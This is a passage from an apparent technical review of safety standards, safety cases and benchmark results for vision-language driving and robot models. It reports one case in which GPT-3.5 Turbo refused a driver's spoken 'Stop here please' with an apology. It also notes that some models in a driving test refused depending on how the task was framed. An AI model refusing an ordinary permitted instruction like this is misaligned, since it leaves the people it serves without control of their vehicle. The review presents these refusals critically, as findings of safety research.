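This small case also has a gap in its strategy. Workers sometimes forget to remove a sign after finishing a job. If the VLM reads that sign correctly and in time, the car slows to 30 on an empty road, and a lorry may come up behind it at 80. The car is then in danger even though all three sub-claims hold. Someone who hadn't already thought of this problem could not have found it from the tree.

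Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, tried to complete a real argument of this kind in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*. They examined Talk2Drive, open-source software that uses a language model to turn a driver's spoken words into a command for the car. They took one hazard, delayed steering, and divided it into two causes, the model failing to do what the driver means and the model answering too late. They then spoke 30 commands to each of four models.

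GPT-3.5 Turbo responded to "Stop here please" with an apology and a refusal. GPT-5.2 took an average of 3.1 seconds to turn speech into a command. With Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the language-model step alone averaged 17.5 seconds and once took 103 seconds. Feakins and colleagues marked both branches of the safety argument as incomplete, partly because they could not say how a monitor for the model would work.

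Thirty commands can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is, as the researchers acknowledge. They also go too far in concluding that models that reason in text are unsuitable for cars, since Alpamayo 2 Edge, NVIDIA's small onboard model, produces a path in under 0.2 seconds. The refusal is the more lasting finding, even though it came from an old model, because the same training that makes a chatbot cautious can make a car disobey an order to stop.

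### ISO 26262: faults and integrity levels

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic equipment. Engineers begin with a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). They list the system's functions and how each could fail, then combine each failure with driving situations. They rate every combination for severity (S, from 1 to 3), exposure (E, from 1 to 4) and controllability (C, from 1 to 3, where 3 means that a driver could hardly prevent the harm).

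The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, reproduce the standard's lookup table. The whole table reduces to a sum:

S + E + C = 10 → ASIL D; 9 → C; 8 → B; 7 → A; 6 or less → QM

QM (quality management) means that ordinary good engineering is enough and the standard adds no safety requirements. Suppose a fault cuts off all sign advice and the car drives into a lane where people are working. With severity 3, exposure 3 and controllability 3 because there is no driver, the sum is 9 and the function needs ASIL C. If an attentive driver could easily brake, controllability drops to 1 and the function needs only ASIL A.

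A VLM can output "80" for a sign showing 30 without any fault in its hardware or software. UL Solutions' *Safe and Secure Autonomy* calls such errors "misbehaviors without fault" and places them outside the scope of ISO 26262.

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 remains current. In March 2026, ISO registered a second working draft of its replacement. UL Solutions' *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the new edition would be published in 2027 at the earliest and would include guidance on applying the software requirements to machine learning.

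### ISO 21448: hazards without a fault

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), numbered ISO 21448 and known as SOTIF, covers hazards caused by inadequate specification or performance, such as when a system misreads a sign or a camera can't see into low sun. It divides driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers then make the known hazards safe and search for unknown ones until few are likely to remain.

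Engineers look for triggering conditions, which are features of a scene that turn a weakness into dangerous behaviour. For a detector that recognises road signs, these include glare, dirt and a sign that the wind has turned. These also affect a VLM, which has many more triggers because it can read. An advertisement on a van may contain the words "road closed", or a sign may refer to an event that ended yesterday. The wording of the prompt can also be a trigger.

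SOTIF also requires a decision about how much risk may remain. Abbaspour and colleagues list principles for this, such as a "positive risk balance", in which the benefits of a function outweigh any new risks it brings. Engineers then turn the chosen principle into a measurable target for each class of scenario, which is hard for scenes nobody has assigned to a class. ISO's second edition was a working draft in July 2026, so the 2022 edition still applies.

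### ISO/PAS 8800: AI in road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both of those standards to AI. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) assigns the AI model to ISO/PAS 8800 and leaves the vehicle function as a whole, along with the parts that are not AI models, to ISO 26262.

The August 2024 draft applies to any AI method. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too fast for detailed requirements to guarantee a low enough risk, so the draft concentrates on principles for building a separate assurance argument for each project. It also covers AI used as a safety mechanism, so a learned checker such as Waymo's validation layer would need its own assurance argument.

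Abbaspour and colleagues give example requirements that engineers might derive for a component that decides whether a car is inside its ODD. The component has to be right at least 99% of the time, make no more than one false classification in ten hours, and lose less than 1% of its accuracy when the satellite position is off by five metres. They offer these figures only as a proof of concept, and the second requirement is much stricter than the first. At five outputs a second, 99% accuracy would permit 1,800 errors among the 180,000 outputs produced in ten hours, although a run of consecutive errors might count as one false classification.

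The component in that example gives only two answers, inside or outside, so it is much easier to score than a VLM. The draft's clause on refining AI safety requirements and its model argument both concern supervised learning, in which people supply the correct answer for each training example. A VLM, however, gets its general knowledge mostly from predicting the next token in web text.

The data requirements are harder to meet. Abbaspour and colleagues report that ISO/PAS 8800 requires a two-way link between each AI safety requirement and the dataset requirements. A carmaker can provide that link for photographs of roadworks that it collected itself. But it usually can't find out which road signs were in the original training data of a VLM it licensed or downloaded.

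Parts of the draft do fit VLMs. It discusses teacher and student models, and it briefly covers whether an AI system's behaviour matches human intentions, though Feakins and colleagues found that discussion too thin. That discussion suggests, among other things, specifying the desired values, which in practice may mean writing rules into the model's prompt and relying on the model to follow them.

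### UL 4600: the case itself

UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, is a standard for the safety case. According to UL, it prescribes topics that the case must address and leaves developers to make the claims and find the evidence. The third edition, from March 2023, is the most recent.

This approach suits VLMs better than a fixed test would, because the developer can add a topic such as "the model reads an advertisement as a road sign". UL describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and its lists of topics as non-exhaustive, so the developer still has to identify topics like this one.

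UL 4600 is written for driving that nobody supervises. It doesn't cover driver inattention, so it only partly fits a car like the Mercedes-Benz CLA, whose driver must watch the road. For driverless cars, *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) combines UL 4600 with ISO 5083, a newer document on automated driving.

None of these road-vehicle standards mentions VLMs or VLAs in its published scope, and no heading in the ISO/PAS 8800 draft mentions language models. The standards still apply to such models, but each carmaker has to work out how to apply them.

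### Standards for robots

Which standard applies to a robot depends on where it works and how it moves. Part 1 of ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and Part 2 covers their integration into a workplace. The 2025 revision of Part 2 absorbed the limits on force and pressure for robots that share a space with people, according to *ISO 25785 humanoid safety standards* on the specialist website Humanoid Liability. These limits protect a worker the arm touches, regardless of which model commanded the movement. They don't help when a VLA picks the wrong bottle and pours solvent into a drink, because the arm can do that without exceeding them.

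ISO 10218 also doesn't cover the risks of a robot that moves around, as ISO noted in the proposal for a new standard on robots that balance themselves. That standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), covers humanoids and is at the committee-draft stage. These robots may fall when they lose power, so cutting the power, the usual emergency measure, can injure someone. A VLA that controls a humanoid therefore needs a fallback that keeps the robot upright or lowers it safely.

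The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A humanoid that clears tables in a home or a café would come under ISO 13482, the service robot standard, whose 2014 edition ISO is about to replace. In April 2026, ISO also began a working draft on datasets for humanoid robots, which addresses machine learning more directly by covering training, validation and test data. But the published scopes of these robot drafts don't mention VLMs or VLAs either.

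### Can a strong checker make the model "QM"?

No established method can develop a model with billions of parameters to ASIL D, so it is appealing to argue that the model doesn't need an ASIL. ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a safety requirement between redundant parts if the parts are independent enough. The argument is that if a simple checker can stop every dangerous action, the checker can be assigned the ASIL and the model can be rated QM.

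*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) argues for relying on a runtime monitor. Its framework, FAME, translates safety goals into formal specifications, checks the AI component against them as it runs, and logs the verdicts. An auditor can then trace each verdict to a safety goal and verify the monitor without understanding the AI component. The monitor counts as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262.

Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm show how a QM rating can mislead. In their example, a feature lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, and an AI component determines whether the car is on one. If the car is on a similar road nearby, the component may mistakenly place it on the motorway, and the car then offers hands-free driving. The driver accepts, and the car computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle.

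They rate this event S2, E2 and C2. The sum is 6, so the component is classed as QM and has no ASIL. They add that the driver is responsible for checking the conditions. The hazard still needs a further assessment of the remaining risk under SOTIF, which requires one whenever severity and controllability are both above zero, even if exposure is rare and nothing has broken.

In this worked example, the remaining risk was assumed to be too high, not measured. The QM rating also depended on a supervising driver, whereas the argument about VLMs depends on a checker. But the reasoning still applies wherever the checker lacks the information that the model got wrong, for example when only the VLM can read the sign that closes a lane.

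For each hazard, engineers could assume that the model's output is as wrong as it can be and ask whether the checker would still prevent the harm. If so, a QM rating for the model is defensible, provided that the checker doesn't share the model's weaknesses. If the checker wouldn't prevent the harm, the model has to meet a safety requirement, even if it is rated QM. A poor model also makes the checker intervene more often, and frequent hard braking is itself dangerous. The QM argument can therefore succeed for particular hazards, but not for a VLM as a whole.

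### RAISE: a safety case for a VLA

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) addresses the hazard of a passenger telling the car to do something dangerous, such as reverse without looking, which earlier safety cases for automated cars had little reason to cover. Their method, RAISE, produces a safety case for cars that take instructions, and they apply it to SimLingo, a small research VLA that drives in the CARLA simulator.

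Yu and colleagues begin with a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). They list five functions of SimLingo, including processing the camera image, reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine situations: being at an intersection, changing lanes, making a U-turn, overtaking, speeding up, holding a steady speed, slowing down, stopping and reversing. For each situation, they describe the effect of a malfunction and rate the risk. They also add "safe events", which an ordinary HARA would not include, to describe what should happen when the car accepts a harmless instruction.

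The results go into two reusable templates, or patterns. One is for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions in each situation, and the other is for arguing that it accepts safe ones. The pairing is sensible because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first pattern. The second should reveal failures like the refusal of "Stop here please" in the Talk2Drive test.

The nine situations describe what the car is doing but little of what surrounds it. "Overtake" may be safe on an empty road but deadly before a bend, so each situation must be divided much further before anyone can label an instruction. Yu and colleagues recognise that safety depends on context, and leave ambiguous or malicious wording, conflicting inputs and uncertainty for later work. Their procedure finds evidence for each claim at the bottom of the tree but has no explicit step for considering evidence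 that contradicts it.

The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, and a context note places it in CARLA, a simulator. Even a perfect argument would therefore establish safety only in simulation. *SimLingo* (2025) reports the model's main closed-loop result, a 67% success rate on 220 routes of about 150 metres each. The model therefore failed about 72 routes in 33 kilometres of driving. A failed route need not involve a crash, but this failure rate is hard to reconcile with "sufficiently safe" in any ordinary sense. *Unifying Language Action Understanding* (2026) reports a higher success rate, 75%, for a newer model in closed-loop evaluation.

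The evidence on instructions is weaker still. SimLingo's developers trained it to follow instructions in one mode and to reject unsafe ones in another. Their main test, which was open-loop, measured how well it followed instructions, with an average success rate of 73%, so it can't support a claim about rejection. To create the training examples and label them as safe or unsafe, the developers replayed the other vehicles along fixed paths. But whether it is safe to overtake depends partly on whether the other driver speeds up, which a vehicle on a fixed path never does.

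CARLA results can still be useful in a safety case. Engineers can use the simulator to compare two designs fairly on the same routes and to test collisions that no one would stage on a road. The results are better for refuting a claim than for supporting one. If SimLingo follows an instruction to drive onto the pavement in CARLA, its developers have found a problem to fix, unless the simulator caused the error. If it rejects the instruction, they still don't know how it would respond to a real passenger's mumbled instruction and a wet camera lens. SimLingo was also trained in CARLA, so the test images resembled its training images even in a town that wasn't in the training data.

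### A qualification test for automotive VLMs

Before writing a safety case, a developer has to choose a model. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues designed their September 2026 workflow for that step. Their test, which asks VLMs to list the road users and traffic lights in 1,000 daytime images, gives each answer an error score:

error score = (objects invented + objects missed) ÷ (all objects in either the answer or the correct list)

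For example, if a scene contains two cars and a pedestrian and the VLM lists two cars and a bus, it has invented one object and missed one. The two lists together contain four different objects, so the score is 50%.

The average scores were 73% for LLaVA, an open model, 51% for GPT-4o and 41% for GPT-4.5-preview. Even GPT-4.5-preview gave a completely correct list for only 29% of the images. All three models were far behind the state of the art by the time the results appeared, so the figures mean little for a car built now.

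All three models missed far more objects than they hallucinated. GPT-4.5-preview missed fewer than GPT-4o (1,591 against 2,123) but hallucinated more (252 against 154). The score penalizes a hallucinated bus and a missed pedestrian equally, so a developer concerned mainly about needless braking might choose a different model from one concerned mainly about collisions. The workflow ranks the models but sets no pass mark, so a developer would have to set one using the safety case's own hazard analysis.

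The researchers also tried a check that could run in a car. LLaVA described each image five times, and GPT-4o compared the first answer with the other four. The check accepted only 62 of the 1,000 answers, of which 57 were right, and rejected the other 938, of which 633 were right. By these counts, 690 of LLaVA's answers were correct, but 78 were perfect in the main test, so the two parts of the work must have judged correctness differently. The models also took six seconds on average to respond.

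In the road-sign case, a test like this could support the sub-claim about reading signs if the developer replaced the object list with a list of signs and added night and rain conditions.

### Missing hazards, unknown data and expired evidence

Every method described here starts from a list of hazards that people must write. RAISE combines five functions with nine situations into 45 pairs. UL 4600 provides lists of topics that developers are expected to extend, and ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the other standards. A passenger may still ask for something that nobody listed, such as "follow that ambulance".

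System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Abbaspour and colleagues and the ISO/PAS 8800 draft recommend or illustrate, offers some help. Engineers list the commands that a component can issue and ask when each would be unsafe, for instance because it came too late or lasted too long. Although a VLM can produce endless sentences, the road-sign adviser can issue only a few commands, such as "slow to 30" or "avoid the left lane". Asking when "slow to 30" would last too long could well have led engineers to the forgotten-sign problem. The same analysis is much harder for a VLA that generates the whole path.

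Carmakers used to be able to trace a component's data from collection to testing, but with a general-purpose model, as Feakins and colleagues point out, they control neither the data nor the training. Unless the developer publishes the pretraining data, a carmaker can't tell how often its country's diversion signs appear in it, if at all, or whether it includes public test images, such as those in the qualification workflow, even if the weights are public. Testing on new photographs that the carmaker has kept private removes the second doubt. Fine-tuning on its own data may reduce the first, but Feakins and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless-looking examples had unintended effects elsewhere.

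Safety evidence also goes out of date when the model changes. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to approve a modified AI system again before they release it, and the draft lists the steps as re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment. This is manageable when the carmaker stores the model in the car and decides when to change it. If the car calls a model on another company's servers, that company may change the model before the carmaker has approved the new version.

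A well-built safety case limits how much work an update causes. In the road-sign example, the analysis of the braking limit still applies to a new VLM because the limit works the same way whatever the model advises. The engineers have to collect new timing logs, because the new model may give longer answers. They can reuse the photographs, but they have to run the new model on all of them, including those of signs that the old model always read correctly.

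## How often driving models misreport the scene

Published error rates for VLMs on driving scenes run from under 1% to over 90%. Some of that spread reflects real differences between models, but much of it comes from what the researchers counted as an error. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues in Gothenburg, for example, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o twice. In *BetterCheck*, they had it describe 500 images from Waymo's cars in short sentences. People judged 99.6% of the sentences correct, and 3% of the descriptions contained a wrong sentence. In a later qualification test on 1,000 images from Boston, the group found at least one error in 77% of GPT-4o's answers.

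The 99.6% covers only what the model mentioned, so a description that leaves out a cyclist can still score 100%. When the group compared the same descriptions with Waymo's labels, GPT-4o had left out 22% of the labelled road users, and MiniCPM-V, a small open model, had left out 74%. The Boston test included both omissions and wrong counts, such as reporting four cars instead of five.

A carmaker therefore has to choose scenes, questions and a scoring rule that match what the VLM will do in the car, because it can't just copy a model's "hallucination rate" into a safety case.

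### What the main measures count

Accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly, is the usual starting point. For yes-or-no questions, it helps to split accuracy by the true answer. If the question is "Is there a pedestrian in the lane?", a wrong "no" is an omission and a wrong "yes" is an invention. When the true answer is yes for a share π of the questions,

accuracy = π × (accuracy when the answer is yes) + (1 − π) × (accuracy when the answer is no)

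If a tenth of the images contain a pedestrian, a model that always answers "no" scores 90% and misses every pedestrian.

The image versus no-image gap is a model's accuracy with the real image minus its accuracy with a blank one. A gap near zero can mean that the model barely uses the image, or that the question's wording reveals the answer.

A single photograph rarely shows whether a van is moving, and when it doesn't, a model should say it can't tell. Giving a definite answer without the evidence for it is called unsupported commitment. The opposite error, unnecessary abstention, is declining to answer when the evidence is there. A test that doesn't let the model abstain will count a lucky guess about the van as correct.

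Gangisetty and colleagues excluded replies they couldn't classify as yes or no from their accuracy figures. This rule is reasonable for comparing models, but it would overstate the accuracy of a model that gave muddled replies to the hardest questions.

### Right answers without a picture

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong et al., 2025) introduced DriveBench, which later work on driving VLMs often starts from. The study gave 12 models driving questions in 17 settings: clean images, 15 kinds of degraded image (such as fog, darkness and a dead camera), and black images that left the models only the text.

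On multiple-choice questions about how a nearby road user was moving, GPT-4o scored 59.0% with clean images and 59.5% with black ones. People scored 93.3% with clean images. On open-ended questions about prediction and planning, GPT-4o's score without images was about 95% of its score with them, although a language model graded the answers.

The questions partly explain how the models could answer without a view of the road. They named the camera and gave the object's position in the image, and a model can often guess from these how a vehicle is moving. In the dataset that Xie and colleagues started from, "going straight" was also the correct answer to 78.6% of the questions about the car's own movement, so they rebalanced it. A human driver who couldn't see the road would stop, but the models mostly gave a plausible answer and no sign that anything was wrong.

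Some models did much worse without a picture. Qwen2-VL-72B fell from 60.0% to 23.5%. Random guessing among three options would score about 33%, so the model was probably declining to answer or replying in a form that the scoring couldn't use. That is safer than guessing, but it widens the gap between scores with and without the picture, just as careful use of the picture would.

*Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) describes a model whose outputs differed strongly between real and blank frames. The difference came entirely from unreadable replies, which made up 54 of 144 replies to blank frames and 1 of 144 to real ones. The model's readable decisions didn't depend on the image. In the same paper, one model gave the same answer to an identical image only 21% of the time, so a changed answer on a blank frame would have been weak evidence that it was using the image.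 A sound comparison of real and blank frames repeats the real image to measure this random variation and counts refusals separately from changed decisions.

### Models that lean towards yes or no

DriveBench used models from 2024. In 2026, Gangisetty and colleagues published a more detailed diagnosis of six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote 26,788 yes-or-no questions about 520 images, from the driver's point of view. The table gives the bad-weather results, in percent.

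| Model | All questions | True answer yes | True answer no | Answers changed by added weather | Negated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream 2B | 60.1 | 76.0 | 46.5 | 13.4 | 36.6 |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 66.7 | 43.8 | 85.8 | 28.1 | 43.2 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 66.7 | 67.8 | 65.8 | 39.3 | 48.6 |
| InternVL3 8B | 75.8 | 85.8 | 67.4 | 27.9 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 76.2 | 72.8 | 79.0 | 34.2 | 73.4 |
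| LLaVA-OV 8B | 78.3 | 74.5 | 81.5 | 32.6 | 44.2 |

SmolVLM and PaliGemma have the same overall accuracy, but SmolVLM gets more than half of the questions wrong when the correct answer is "yes". That makes it far more dangerous than PaliGemma if the question is whether fog hides a hazard. The strongest biases are in the weaker models. Of the three models that score 76 to 78%, only InternVL3 has a large bias, which is towards "yes".

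A good model can still heavily favor one answer on other questions. On a set of junction images from the nuScenes dataset, Qwen2.5-VL had the best overall accuracy, 78.8%, but was right on only 51.3% of the questions whose true answer was "yes". By the formula above, these figures imply that about a quarter of the questions had a true answer of "yes", so answering "no" every time would have scored around 75%.

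When Gangisetty and colleagues added fog, rain and snow to 24 clear scenes, the models changed between 13% and 39% of their answers. It is hard to say how many should have changed, because some questions have the same answer in any weather. Still, Moondream's 13% fits its poor results on clear daytime scenes, where it was right only 37% of the time because it kept recommending bad-weather precautions.

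The models had the most trouble with negated questions, such as whether headlights are *not* required, where the negation reverses the correct answer. Five of the six models scored between 37% and 52%, while random guessing would score 50%. Qwen2.5-VL scored 73%, but only 57% on the nuScenes junctions. This weakness matters most in cars that take spoken instructions, such as "don't stop here".

The models were better at naming what was in view than at judging what it meant for the driver. At junctions, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered 87% of perception questions and 57% of hazard questions. Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, since Gangisetty and colleagues used fixed rules to derive every correct answer from existing labels, and a rule about when a driver should slow down won't suit every scene. Such disagreements can't explain why a model would answer "yes" whatever the picture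 shows.

### Answering when the evidence is missing

None of these tests rewards a model for declining to answer. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) introduces DriveAnswer, a benchmark that does. Each question comes with two sets of images of the same scene. One set contains everything needed to answer, and the model should answer. The other lacks something essential, such as the earlier frames that would show whether a car is moving or the view from a second camera, and the model should abstain. The images are sharp in both sets, and the relevant car is often still visible in the second.

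The main test has 2,830 such pairs. Gemma-4-12B, an open model from Google, did best of the five models tested without extra training. It answered 67.31% of the questions correctly when the evidence was sufficient, but still gave a definite answer 30.42% of the time when the evidence was missing. It handled both halves correctly in 44.35% of the pairs.

The strictest score also requires the model to mark the evidence by drawing a box around every relevant object. A box counts if its overlap with the reference box is at least half of the total area the two cover. Gemma met all three requirements (answering, abstaining and locating the evidence) on only 21.55% of the questions. Qwen3-VL-8B did so on 7.49% and the other three models on almost none, largely because their boxes were in the wrong place.

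Qwen3-VL's results on motion show how misleading ordinary accuracy can be. It answered 83% of the motion questions correctly when it had sufficient evidence, but it also declined to answer when the evidence was insufficient for only 1% of them, because it gave an answer about motion whether or not the images showed any.

Training on this task improved both models substantially. Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das trained Gemma on 13,215 pairs from other scenes. Examples of when to answer and when to abstain cut unsupported commitment from 30.42% to 0.42%, but the strictest score was still only 42.79% because the model's boxes were poor. Adding examples of correct boxes raised that score to 62.37%, and adding an objective that linked the two halves of each pair raised it to 63.29%. The same training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's strictest score from 7.49% to 62.83%.

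The 0.42% is encouraging but probably too good to expect on the road. The training and test scenes came from the same dataset, with the same kinds of question and ways of withholding evidence, so the models may partly have learned how this benchmark removes evidence. Mud on a lens or a lorry blocking the view would be a different test. Abstaining also helps only if the driving software acts on it. If half a bicycle is visible behind a parked van, a careful driver assumes there is a cyclist, and software that receives "cannot tell" has to slow the car down.

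### Larger, newer and driving-specific models

Most of the detailed evidence comes from open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, which take little compute to test and are about the size a car's onboard computer can run. Whether this evidence applies to other models depends on the kind of error.

*DriveHierarchy* (2026) compared 15 models with between 2 and 78 billion parameters on the same questions. Their accuracy in judging whether a certain object was in the scene ranged from 50% to 74%, and size helped only a little. Qwen3-VL improved from 69% to 74% between 2 and 32 billion parameters, and InternVL3.5 from 62% to 65% between 2 and 38 billion. Size mattered more for estimating distance. On one such task, Qwen3-VL's score rose from 26 to 47 between 2 and 8 billion parameters, then stayed level.

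Training on driving data gives uneven results. ReasonDrive, a 7-billion-parameter driving model in the same comparison, was better than every general model at predicting what another road user would do next, scoring 79%. But it was the worst of all 15 models at determining whether an object was present, scoring 50%, which is no better than chance.

In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models, including NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, on images degraded with glare, fog, motion blur or lens smears. No model lost more than about two percentage points on questions from the French driving theory test. Scores fell further on questions about which objects were where. Glare lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score from 42% to 30%, and Alpamayo 1.5 dropped from 50% to 45% with glare and 44% with a smeared lens. The theory questions also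 test general driving knowledge, so a model can answer many of them without a clear view, and a carmaker that used only those questions would underestimate the effect of glare.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) checked whether driving models' stated reasoning matched the scene. Each simple scene, built in the CARLA simulator, had one critical feature, such as a pedestrian or a red light. A panel of three language models judged whether the reasoning mentioned that feature and whether it described others that weren't there. The panel's judgments closely matched human judgments on 200 samples.

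In simulated pedestrian scenes, 60 to 72% of the texts from ORION, a research VLA, described something that was not there, compared with 3 to 21% for two Alpamayo models. ORION did worse even though it was trained in CARLA, the simulator used for the test. The Alpamayo models were trained on real roads, so the simulator's images differed from their training data. When a pedestrian stood in the vehicle's lane 10 to 20 metres away, ORION failed to mention them three times out of four, compared with about one time in four for the Alpamayo models.

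A model may have detected an object that its text leaves out. The Alpamayo models mentioned a parked car beside their path nearly every time from far away, but only 57% and 72% of the time at 10 to 20 metres, when it no longer affected their driving. NVIDIA trained them to state the causes of a decision, and a harmless parked car isn't one. That explanation doesn't apply to a red light, which both models mentioned only half the time at the same distance.

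None of these tests includes the strongest general models of late 2026, but *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested four of them in a real Toyota Corolla. The models received camera frames and controlled the steering and speed as the car drove slowly around a course of cones in a car park. The car could keep moving while a model worked out its next command. Each model had up to three attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed the course on its second attempt. No other attempt by any model, including Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, got past halfway.

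DrivingBench measures performance on the whole task, so it gives no hallucination rate. A model may leave the course because it mislocated a cone, or because it located the cone correctly but responded too late. How the information was formatted and how the task was described also affected whether a model drove or refused.

These types of error are worth testing for in any model, large or small, because GPT-4o and much smaller models all guessed without evidence, and models built for driving made omissions. The error rates don't transfer between models, however. Even models of the same size differed in whether they leaned towards yes or no and how strongly, so there is no basis for applying a figure from Moondream to GPT-6 Astra or to a carmaker's own model.

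### From a misread scene to a different path

A wrong description matters on the road only if it changes how the car moves. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (2026) describes one case in a closed-loop simulator, with a stationary vehicle in the car's path. The car slowed down with normal images, and also when three-quarters of the image tokens were randomly discarded. With no images, it carried on along nearly the same path as the human driver in the original recording, where the road had been clear. A model can thus follow a sensible-looking route without any images, and an open-loop test against the original recording would have given it a good score.

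On an empty suburban road in CARLA, Alpamayo 1.5 failed to finish the route in all four of Nguyen, Guo and colleagues' trials. It got stuck, and its text described speed bumps and animals that weren't there. Experiments that alter the text are needed to determine whether such text causes the movement or only accompanies it.

The largest study of this kind is *When and How Severely*, by Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), both NVIDIA employees. They ran Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 recorded clips of real driving, first with clean images and then with each of eight disturbances. Four were random noise of increasing strength, two made the image darker or brighter, and two added fog. That gave 15,968 pairs of clip and disturbance.

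The test added random noise to each pixel, with a standard deviation (σ) of 10, 30, 50 or 70. The error for each clip was the average distance between the model's path and the human driver's path. The safe limit was the highest σ at which this error stayed within 15% of its value on clean images. For all clips combined, the limit was 50.

The overall limit hides large differences between scenarios. For each scenario, the next table gives the limit, the share of disturbed runs in which the model's stated reason changed, and the share of those runs with very large path changes.

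| Scenario | Clips | Noise limit (σ) | Stated reason changed | Of these, very large path change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping in lane | 213 | 50 | 26% | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 39% | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 | 28% | 6.8% |
| Intersection | 344 | 70 | 36% | 8.8% |
| Stop signal | 302 | 70 | 25% | 11.8% |
| Nudging right | 7 | 30 | 39% | 13.6% |

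A single limit of 50 for "camera noise" would make a carmaker restrict the car needlessly at stop signals. It would also allow too much noise for nudging right around a parked vehicle, which requires knowing precisely where the lane ends, although seven clips are too few to settle the limit for that maneuver. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that traffic lights and crossing vehicles stand out enough to be recognized despite noise, whereas lane edges and gaps are subtler.

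A scenario with a high noise limit can still have severe failures. Stop signals tolerate the most noise tested, but when the model's stated reason changed there, the path change was very large four times as often as in lane keeping. This makes sense, because switching from "stop" to "go" alters the path much more than misjudging a lane edge. Across all disturbed runs, whether or not the stated reason changed, very large path changes occurred in about 3% of runs at stop signals and intersections and in 0.8% in lane keeping. Priyadershi and Frtunikj therefore propose listing both a noise limit and a rate of severe failure for each scenario in the ODD.

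The limits are less certain than they look in the table. Among the clips with a scenario label, the average error at σ = 70 was 2.214 metres and the allowed maximum was 2.209, so the overall limit would have been 70 instead of 50 if the error had been half a centimetre smaller. When the researchers redrew the clips at random many times, the stop-signal limit was 70 in only 56% of the draws. The allowance is also 15% of the error on clean images, so it is larger where the model is already less accurate. The average clean-image error was 2.47 metres at stop signals, which allows an extra 37 centimetres, and 1.31 metres in lane keeping, which allows an extra 20. This rule may account for part of the apparent tolerance at stop signals.

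### What a changed reason says about the path

The disturbances changed Alpamayo R1's stated reason in 5,443 of the 15,968 pairs. In those pairs, the path moved an average of 21.8 metres from the path on clean images, compared with 4.1 metres when the stated reason stayed the same.

These figures don't mean that the car ended up 21.8 metres from where it should have been. They combine the displacement at all 64 points of the path, and they must be much larger than the typical displacement at one point, since even under the heaviest noise the average path lay only about 2.2 metres from the human driver's. If Priyadershi and Frtunikj used the standard formula, the square root of the summed squares, the typical displacement at a point is the total divided by the square root of 64:

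21.8 ÷ 8 ≈ 2.7 metres, against 4.1 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.5 metres

A changed reason is a useful warning that the path has changed too. Path changes were equally large whether the reason was partly edited or completely rewritten, so the amount of rewriting adds no further information.

To describe the severity of the 5,443 path changes, Priyadershi and Frtunikj fitted a set of overlapping bell curves to them and found that six fit best. The six resulting bands average 5.3, 16.0, 29.4, 47.2, 76.0 and 124.2 metres on the same combined scale. Two-thirds of the cases fall in the lowest two bands, and about 5% fall in the highest two, which are the "very large" changes in the table. Strong noise and extra brightness produced similar average changes, 23.3 and 21.0 metres, but 7.5% of the strong-noise cases fell in the top two bands, compared with 4.9% of the brightness cases. Six bands don't necessarily mean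 that the model fails in six distinct ways, because this method tends to split any distribution with a long tail into several bands.

These numbers don't measure collisions, because the test was open-loop and the study did not record which paths would have hit something or broken a traffic rule. Moving half a metre to the right beside a cyclist could kill someone, even though it is a much smaller change than stopping 15 metres early on an empty road, which is usually harmless. The bands can be used to choose which cases to replay in a closed-loop simulator, but they can't replace severity in a hazard analysis.

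### Methods that catch or reduce the errors

The simplest way to detect invented objects is to have the model describe an image more than once, since only real objects should appear in every description. In BetterCheck, each model described an image three times. The software then split the descriptions into sentences and asked the same model whether the other descriptions supported each one, so that it could drop unsupported sentences.

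When GPT-4o checked its own sentences, it accepted 59% of the wrong ones and rejected 9% of the correct ones. Out of 10,000 sentences, about 40 would be wrong, and the check would remove 16 of those along with about 850 correct ones. The share of correct sentences would rise only from 99.6% to 99.7%. LLaVA, which makes more mistakes, gained a little more, from about 86% to 89%, but accepted three-quarters of its wrong sentences. Self-checking can miss errors because a model that mistakes a postbox for a pedestrian will often make the same mistake three times in a row.

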